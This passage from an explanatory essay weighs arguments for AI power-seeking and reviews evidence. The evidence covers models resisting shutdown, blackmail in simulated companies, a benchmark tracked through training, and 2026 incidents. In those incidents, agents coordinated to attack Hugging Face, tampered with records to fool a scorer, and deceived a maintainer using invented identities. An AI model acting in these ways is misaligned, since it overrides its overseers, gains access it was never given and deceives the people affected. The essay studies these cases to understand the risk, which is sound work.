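Gallow also describes outcomes in more detail, including which choice the agent made, so an agent can care how it reached a result as well as what the result was. A captain might value, for its own sake, arriving at the northern port having kept her small engine, and she can't do that if she fits the larger one. When outcomes are this detailed, no lottery is available after both choices, so inclusion and interiority can never rank the choices. Gallow thinks this is the right way to model the danger, because we shouldn't assume that an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi would be willing to interrupt its calculations to overpower humanity.

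Gallow proves that, for any two actions, random desires are as likely to favour the first as the second. With three or more actions, though, some may be more likely than others to come out best, and he finds three biases.

**Leaving less to chance.** Suppose one action leads to a single world for certain, while two others each lead to one of four equally likely worlds. An average of four worlds' utilities is less likely to be extreme than the utility of one world, so the certain action is more likely than either of the others to be the best or the worst. If desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the agent chooses the certain action about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent.

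**Keeping its desires.** Suppose the agent can choose between *a* and *b* later, but would certainly choose *a* if it changed its desires now. It then has two possible futures if it keeps its desires and one if it changes them. If we know no more about any one of these three futures than about the others, there is a two-in-three chance that the best one involves keeping its desires. Gallow considers keeping desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires it.

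An agent will probably choose the option that leaves it more choices later. Suppose it is offered a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. The first day's prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so the agent will probably wait. This holds both for an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it and for one that works out in advance what it will want to do at each later step.

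The third bias is the closest to power-seeking, but Gallow argues that it is not a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either stop and stay alive for certain, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Many more plans begin with playing than with stopping, so an agent that picks a complete plan at the start will probably play, provided its desires are drawn at random from a normal distribution.

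This conclusion depends on treating "survived after one round" and "survived after two rounds" as unrelated outcomes. Most agents that wanted to survive would value them about equally, just as a sophisticated agent in Dreamland would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another. When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* in 2023, some commenters objected to the independence assumption for a similar reason. They argued that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly.

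Whether an agent would want a new resource or technology also depends on how similar its options are. Suppose a heating system can set a room to 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and an upgrade would change the settings to 10, 20 and 30. Both versions have three settings, so if the value of each temperature is independent of the rest, an agent with a random goal is no more likely to prefer the upgrade than the original. But if nearby temperatures have nearly the same value, the original settings are almost one option while the new ones are three. The upgrade would then be better for about two thirds of random goals.

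Another commenter on the draft pointed out that a result about complete plans doesn't show how an agent will begin. Any particular plan that starts by improving technology could be as likely to be worse than a given alternative as better, even if nearly all of the best plans start that way. Gallow replied that agents are biased towards such first steps because more plans contain them, but biased against them because their results are less predictable. He did not know which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example.

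### Whether removing people keeps options open

Gallow doubts that removing people would leave an agent with more choices, even if they might switch it off. Other agents force decisions on us, so a future without people might contain fewer choices. A plan to eliminate humanity would depend on how people responded, which is hard to predict, so it might leave more to chance. People might also help the agent get what it wants. Gallow also points out that one option can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

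The first reason is weaker if we care about power rather than the number of decisions an agent faces. A manager whose staff bring her forty problems a day makes more decisions than one with a quiet office, but she may have less control over what happens. The point about help is stronger. People can stop an agent from reaching some outcomes but make others possible, through trade or specialist knowledge. Deciding whether to remove them could therefore be like choosing between A and B. An agent that would be satisfied as long as nobody switched it off might prefer to remove the threat, while one with a single ambitious project might do better with human partners. A superintelligent agent that could do everything people do would have less reason to keep them.

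### Where Tarsney and Gallow agree

Tarsney and Gallow agree that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, and in particular that a randomly chosen agent will tend to favour options that leave it more choices later. Tarsney counts survival and resources as partial examples of this. Gallow doesn't think the agent is in general more likely than not to favour either one, mainly because he allows it to care about everything else that comes with them.

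They also agree with Thorstad that an agent may have a use for power and still not pursue it. Gallow won't try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people have told him that the drawbacks of seeking power would be much smaller for a superintelligence. He replies that this assumes something about its desires, because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want. He is right about time and effort, but less so about the risk of failure, which greater skill can reduce whatever the agent wants. The gamble for absolute power shows how much difference this could make.

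Neither Gallow nor Tarsney argues that real AI systems will have random goals. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that we should treat a system's desires as random if nobody has planned them carefully. Tarsney says his arguments leave open that future agents might predictably be disinclined to seek power, or have values that make their power harmless. Thorstad takes Gallow's results to show that we can't establish a dangerous form of power-seeking without substantial assumptions about the agents, including how they learn and what they learn from. Gallow thinks we need empirical work to find out what AI systems are likely to want, and whether they will want anything at all.

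## Whether trained AI systems seek power

Since 2025, researchers have done some of the empirical work that Gallow thinks we need. They give trained AI systems a chance to gain access to something, obtain resources or avoid shutdown, and see whether the systems take it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents also did such things against real organisations without anyone asking them to.

It isn't obvious what this behaviour shows. Suppose an office manager asks a new assistant to book meeting rooms, and a month later she finds that he has a key to the finance office. A colleague may have told him to fetch it, he may have copied a predecessor who had one, or he may have misread a note saying he would need "access to all rooms". None of these would show that he seeks power. It would be stronger evidence if he took the key because it was useful to him. Even then, he may have needed one form from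 the finance office for one booking, or he may pick up every key he can because keys are often useful.

An AI system's behaviour counts as evidence of power-seeking only if the system gains access, resources or running time beyond what its task requires, and does so because these things are useful. Researchers also have to rule out that it was following an instruction, imitating an example or making a reasonable guess about an ambiguous prompt. They can then ask whether the system sought only the particular thing it gained or seeks such things in general.

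Trained agents can also acquire more than they need out of habit. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with keys and chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still collected every key, though only half were useful. They collected the extra keys because training had taught them to pick up keys, though the behavior looks like hoarding.

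Pierucci and colleagues also cite a review that found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking in the systems of its time, probably because those systems weren't sophisticated enough. A defender of the theory can use this explanation to dismiss any system that doesn't seek power. But that becomes harder as systems improve, so the behaviour of the most capable agents of 2026 is better evidence for or against the theory than that of earlier models.

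### Finishing the questions after a shutdown notice

In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether language models would let themselves be switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the design. The models worked through a series of questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. They concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be difficult to eliminate.

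This design measures what a model does, so a model that quietly avoided the script would count as resisting. Writing a speech about wanting to live would not count if the model still let the script run.

The reason a model resists shutdown is harder to establish. Instrumental convergence predicts that a model with questions left to answer will resist so that it can finish them, just as Omohundro's chess robot would resist so that it could keep playing. The rival explanation is that the model was trying to obey. Someone had asked it to answer the questions, and if the prompt didn't make clear that the shutdown took priority, the model may have guessed wrong about which request mattered more.

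Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping the questions and the script the same and changing only the instructions. If resistance disappears once they plainly tell the model to allow the shutdown, ambiguity was probably the cause. Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance may be difficult to eliminate, which suggests that the problem was more than one badly worded sentence. But resistance would be most worrying when, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* puts it, both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

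The same paper argues that most of the results for twelve of the models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates three claims: that some leading systems now resist shutdown in some situations, that some future ones will do so unless people intervene substantially, and that some will do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The experiment bears directly on the first claim. To infer the third from it, we would need to know whether a model that avoids a script to finish a quiz would also do so if this caused terrible harm to people. Thorstad's distinction between seeking some money and robbing a bank applies here too.

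### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested how far models would go to achieve their goals when they faced obstacles in a simulated workplace where they could act. In the blackmail experiments, a model could try to prevent an imminent event. According to passages reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), systems from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to do harm. They resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to actions that could have led to someone's death.

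The phrase "at least some willingness" covers both a model that blackmails someone once in a hundred attempts and one that nearly always does. Pierucci and colleagues describe the behaviour as frequent, and name Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 among the models involved. They say the models chose such tactics when these seemed useful for achieving an objective or staying in operation.

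Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation here than in the shutdown study, because models acknowledged they were breaking the rules as they did it. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour came from deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion or error.

Imitation is harder to rule out. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, including familiar stories in which a character learns a rival's secret just as the rival is about to ruin him. A model that continues such a story may produce blackmail because that is what usually happens next. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Pierucci and colleagues point out. This could bias the results either way, since a model might hide its worst behaviour or play along with what it takes to be a drama. When Anthropic published the report, it knew of no case of this kind in the real-world use of any company's models.

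### A benchmark followed through training

If training makes AI systems seek power, tests of the same model at many points during training should show the tendency growing. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reports such tests on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model whose developers have released copies from many stages of its training.

The model first learns to imitate worked examples and then learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for instance by running the model's code, and rewards the correct ones. One might expect instrumental behaviour most from this stage, because the model learns directly from whether it succeeds.

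Alparslan and colleagues used InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark with 76 tasks. The tasks test for signs of six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

| Stage of training | Instrumental responses | 95% confidence interval |
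|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose before and during the early part of RLVR, then fell to less than half its initial level. Comparing only the first and last rows would have missed the rise. On 13 tasks, the model gave an instrumental response after the imitation stage but not at the end, and on three it did the reverse. The rate for a larger model in the same family fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between the same two stages.

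The researchers also checked whether the wording of the tasks could explain the pattern. They labelled 41 of the prompts as harmful in tone and 35 as neutral, and recorded whether each prompt appealed to the social good or presented humans as an obstacle. Together, these features explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. The researchers then removed the part of the scores that a simple classifier could use to tell harmful prompts from neutral ones, and the scores still fell by the same amount from the first stage to the last.

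The peak is much less certain than the table suggests. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge the same responses, and at step 200 it agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of them, when we would expect 50 per cent if one judge's answers were coin tosses. Agreement on the final model was 88 per cent, but GPT-4o found nothing instrumental in 67 of those 76 responses, so a judge that classified every response as non-instrumental would have agreed with it just as often. The average score also fell by only about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224, so the cut-off at 0.5 makes the decline look steeper.

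Even a high score on this benchmark would have shown only that instrumental reasoning appeared in a piece of text, not that the model sought power. Alparslan and colleagues say that such text doesn't establish a corresponding goal inside the model. The same caution applies to work that Pierucci and colleagues cite, in which researchers asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, in closer agreement with expected-utility theory, and expressed more opposition to having their values changed. Those answers resemble goal-content integrity, but a model can express a preference without acting to protect it.

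### The attack on Hugging Face

The 2026 incidents provide evidence about how trained AI systems act. On 8 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a computer security benchmark. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

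These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote for themselves as they worked. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

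The designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and within four hours they had found a way to produce the right flag for any task. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, they spent the next five days in organised research teams trying to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face because they thought it held information that would help. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never switched on the check they expected, so their original cheat would have worked.

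METR used AI systems to look for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
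| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Understanding or reaching the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of the agents, though the investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the agents as stealing solutions to the benchmark, which METR now thinks was the less important aim.

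The prompt told each agent to use only the intended weakness and said that it would fail if it did anything else, so unclear instructions cannot explain the attack. In a sample of transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task, and no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of it. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra".

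Instructions may still have played a part, because the agents also received requests from one another. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases. An agent that joined because another gave it an assignment may have been obeying what it had learned to treat as an order. Such assignments don't explain why the first agents began, and only a quarter of the 100 agents cited one.

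Some agents showed restraint. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the access it had gained. But METR found that such hesitation very rarely limited what agents did. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. If the agents had values like those that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, those values were usually too weak to stop them.

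### What the attack lacked

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed the attack in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026. According to the summary 80,000 Hours published with them, he thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main escalations it lacked were agents seeing humans as obstacles to overcome and wanting to take over completely.

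METR's findings support him on the first point. In the cases METR saw, agents that planned to tamper with their own records said they wanted to trick the automated scorer and never mentioned tricking a person. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst cases his team found, an agent gave a harmful code change a misleading description.

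Even so, the comparison with a takeover is based partly on outward similarities. The agents combined their efforts, gained access they weren't supposed to have and tried to conceal what they had done, all of which a takeover would probably require. Students who break into a school office to find out how staff will mark an exam do the same things. Whether such a group is dangerous to a government depends on what it wants, and both of the escalations that Christiano found missing concern what the agents want.

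### Deceiving a maintainer

The first escalation did appear, on a small scale, in another incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

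In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and clearly treated a maintainer as an obstacle to get past. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

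Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other models in none of their 44. The runs were not independent, so these rates are less informative than they look. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

AISI's runs also help show whether ambiguous instructions explain this behavior, because the instructions varied by accident. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. Agents in other runs behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behavior. But AISI had not specifically told any of the agents to stay away from real people, and it had deliberately given them internet access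 and switched off some of the developers' safety filters.

The agent may also have mistaken its situation for a test. AISI can't yet say when the agent knew that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. If it believed that the maintainer was a fictional character, its behaviour is closer to Anthropic's simulated blackmail than to a real attempt to deceive someone. It would still be dangerous, because an agent that can't tell a test from reality may harm real people.

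AISI's explanation is that the agent acted as it did to complete its task, and that deception was a by-product. None of the agents tried to break out of AISI's test environment or attack its systems, which fits this explanation, since an agent that wanted as much access as possible would have had some reason to try.

### Scores, power or a role

There are at least three explanations for why training would produce agents like these.

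The simplest explanation is that developers reward models for high scores and so get models that pursue them. The 80,000 Hours summary attributes this view to Christiano and adds that such models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people, and that punishing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. The attack on Hugging Face fits this explanation well, since nearly all the agents sought information about the scorer. It also fits METR's finding that the agents put great effort into tampering with records of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. METR suggests that, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning, the agents may have learned that scorers ignore it.

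It doesn't explain why agents gave up their own chances to help others. Some risked failing their own task, or ended their run early, to send back information that could only benefit the rest. Many of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and one reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". But even then, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help. A habit of cooperating, learned in training, could explain why they did.

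Rewards for correct answers don't always make a model more instrumental. In Alparslan and colleagues' study, instrumental responses became rarer as training with these rewards went on. They suggest that such training may narrow a model's behaviour to the kinds of reasoning that solve the problems. If a model can get its reward only by solving an equation, it has little opportunity to learn that gaining access to other computers is useful. The agents in the Hugging Face attack may have had more opportunity. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If using the boards helped some agents score higher, training would have reinforced the behaviour, but METR didn't investigate how it arose.

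Theories of power-seeking suggest the second explanation, which Dario Amodei describes and then criticises in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. On this account, developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many environments. Gaining power helps in most of them, so the model learns to seek power everywhere, either as a tendency of its own or because its reasoning about each new task leads it to do so.

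Amodei, who heads Anthropic, thinks this position "mistakes a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a definitive proof. He says that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often a neat story turns out to be wrong, and how hard it is to predict from first principles what a model will learn from millions of environments. He particularly doubts the assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex. He therefore rejects the claim that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable.

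Amodei accepts a more moderate version of the worry. He argues that training produces many strange and unwanted behaviours, for many reasons, and that some will be coherent and persistent, and some of those destructive. A system that is intelligent, acts on its own and is hard to control is therefore dangerous even if no one can predict how it will go wrong. Turner's objections to counting goals lead to a similar position. The two incidents happened six months after Amodei wrote, and they fit his moderate version. A theorist could have predicted that agents would want more access, but could hardly have predicted that they would sacrifice themselves for one another to defeat a check that didn't exist.

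Amodei also offers the third explanation. Before developers train a model to do tasks, it learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing and picks up many humanlike motives and characters, which he calls personas. Later training may mostly select among these personas instead of giving the model a new goal. Some of the writing is science fiction about machines that rebel. A model could therefore seek power because it has taken on the persona of someone who enjoys power, not because it has worked out that power would be useful.

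The reason a model seeks power would affect how to prevent it. If the model reasons that power would help with its task, then making power less useful for that task should reduce the behaviour. If it is playing a power-hungry character, it might seek power even when this is useless for the task, and developers would do better to change the text it is trained on or the character that training selects.

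The incidents don't show whether the agents had learned a goal or were playing a role. Agents on the message board wrote about their "peers", the "collective" and altruism, as characters in a story about a resistance movement might. People who really are cooperating also talk this way, and a model that learned to write from people has no other vocabulary for it. The three causes can also work together. A model might learn from text how conspirators behave and learn from its rewards when conspiring is useful. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out, after serious incidents, what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives.

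### Access for a task or power in general

The behaviour of the Hugging Face agents meets most of the conditions for evidence of power-seeking. They gained unauthorised access because they expected it to be useful, and they understood that it was outside their task. Neither ambiguity nor imitation is a good explanation for why hundreds of agents kept this up for days and adjusted their methods as they learned. It is much less clear whether they wanted power for anything beyond ExploitGym.

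Three findings suggest a more general aim. Two thirds of the 100 agents wanted infrastructure or credentials that they could share. Agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting to pass on. One agent reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that "generic capabilities could be useful for my peer community". Seeking such capabilities is close to seeking power, defined as the ability to achieve a range of goals, for a group whose members had many different tasks.

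But those tasks all came from one benchmark with one scorer, so tools for deceiving that scorer could help hundreds of agents without being useful for anything else. The agents' behavior after the break-in also suggests a narrower aim. They had gained deep access to Hugging Face, which much of the AI industry relies on, and that access would be valuable for many goals. Yet they found little there about the scorer, and activity directed at Hugging Face dropped sharply, partly because many runs, including those of the main coordinators, had just ended.

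By 13 July, some agents had obtained administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's systems. METR does not know whether or how the agents used them. An agent that seeks power only for its task should lose interest in such credentials once the task is over. But each agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so nobody could observe what it would have done next.

Short runs also provide limited evidence about more ambitious power-seeking. Bostrom and Tarsney both expect agents to be most tempted by power when near-absolute power is within reach, but the Hugging Face agents had a few days to retrieve a flag. METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances.

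## How the ability to achieve goals could feed its own growth

An AI system skilled at AI research could help to build a more skilled system, which could help to build another. The fourth step of the argument about AI relies on this feedback. A stolen password, by contrast, lets an agent do something it couldn't do before but doesn't make it any better at stealing the next one.

Good concluded in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once a machine could outdo people at designing machines. This also requires that the gains from one machine to the next not shrink too quickly. Suppose a machine with an ability score of 100 designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, which designs one that scores 117.5. Each machine is better than its designer, but if the gains keep halving, none will reach 120. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers,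 who thinks the key issue is whether an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

### The return on reinvestment

Yudkowsky calls the deciding quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra intellectual work a system gains by using its intellectual work to improve itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. The reaction keeps growing if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

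The level doubled that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of the fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had averaged 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both how much growth each round produces and how long the round takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes both in a model of AI research that combines the gain in research productivity from better AI, the growing difficulty of further improvements, and the delay before an improvement makes research more productive.

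Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work put in. For example, 1,000 units of work might produce an improvement of 3 units, and reinvesting those 3 would raise the total improvement only to about 3.0013. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, with no single system contributing more than a small part. In an "intelligence explosion", one system improves very quickly by rewriting its software or getting more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

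Yudkowsky's argument for taking an intelligence explosion seriously starts from evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more selection. An AI could also use its discoveries to give itself a larger or faster brain, which people have never been able to do. Yudkowsky admits that the evolutionary part is extremely oversimplified. It also concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and engineers working on neural networks could run out of easy improvements at a quite different point.

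Bostrom expresses the same question as a ratio in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*:

rate of increase in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Here "optimization power" means the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whereas Yudkowsky's measure is of how strongly an agent steers outcomes. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for each unit of improvement. Once the system does most of the work on itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed interest rate. For each doubling to take less time than the last, recalcitrance would have to fall.

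### A model of the feedback

A simple model shows when this would happen. Let *A* be an AI system's ability at AI research and *X* the total research effort so far. Suppose that

*A* = *X*ʳ,

and that new effort arrives at a rate proportional to *A*, because the AI does the research.

To double *A*, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI is now twice as able and supplies effort twice as fast, so each doubling takes

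2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go as follows.

| *r* | Effort compared with the previous doubling | Months for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, … |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, … |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96, … |

The table shows that AI progress can accelerate even if improvements become harder to find, as critics often argue they will. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 40 per cent more effort than the last, but progress still speeds up because the AI's capacity for work grows by 100 per cent. Increasing difficulty prevents acceleration only if each doubling takes at least twice as much effort as the one before.

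With *r* = 2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings, and so infinite ability, within about 41 months. Real systems can't reach infinite ability. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that *r* must fall below 1 as progress approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are. They use "intelligence explosion" for a period that compresses years of advances into months or less. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for growth to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as people and chips.

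### Estimates of *r*

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, use a more general model. The quality of AI software, *A*, improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where *E* is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much faster a larger workforce makes progress, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Then *r* = λ/β. If AI does all the research, *E* is proportional to *A*, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The simple model is the case where λ = 1.

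Their figures come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The three 90 per cent intervals are 1.07 to 3.21, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so only the first is entirely above 1. In the simple model, each doubling would take about three times as long as the last if *r* were 0.38, and about two thirds as long if *r* were 2.71. The data are therefore compatible with both an explosion and progress that soon fades.

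As an illustration, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, progress would be more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, or about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

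A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but as Chan and colleagues note, one would expect some researchers to duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and progress would slow very slightly instead of becoming ten times as fast. A likely reason for the high figure is that the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together. If an analysis leaves out computing power, its estimate of the researchers' effect will include some of the effect of computing power. Chan and colleagues accept that this could make the estimates of *r* too high.

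Other problems with the data could bias the estimates either way. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and treat many mediocre researchers as equivalent to a few brilliant ones. Allowing for these could raise *r*.

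Eth and Davidson had already concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Both later worked on the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the two conclusions are not independent. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the process with computing power held fixed, and adds an initial jump in speed when AI first takes over the research. In an online discussion of the simulation, one reader complained that half the inputs to one of the estimates came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

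### What could slow the feedback

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is the most thorough philosophical case against an explosion. He argues that an explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth, because good ideas become harder to find, the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and physical resources run short. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance.

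The estimates of *r* already allow for ideas becoming harder to find. The observation about performance is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Each doubling of the computing power used in training has added about 4.5 points, which is the pattern Thorstad describes. But the size of a point is arbitrary, and the feedback depends on how much more research a company gets done for each extra point. If each point increases research by a fixed percentage, a steady rise in points gives exponential growth in research.

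Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Suppose that training an AI system involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, training will still cost half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve holds it back. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Anthropic's model Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint.

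Experiments could be another bottleneck, because researchers need computing power to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. But *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster.

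Whether this answer works depends on how large experiments have to be. If a company doubles the efficiency of training, it can train a system that is effectively twice as large on the same chips. An experiment that has to be a tenth of the size of that system will then use as many chips as before. Chan and colleagues report that a software explosion seems impossible if experiments must keep growing in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, the obstacle may disappear. Some methods already extrapolate from very small systems to much larger ones, but nobody knows how far this can go.

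Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used in training. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further achieves nothing until the company gets more chips. Algorithmic progress so far has mostly helped large systems, as this model would suggest. But developers have been expecting to use more and more computing power, so they may simply have looked for algorithms that suit it.

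The time that research takes could also slow this growth. The largest training runs can last three months or more, and a more intelligent researcher can't speed up a run that is already under way. Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving a model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this could go.

### From better software to more power

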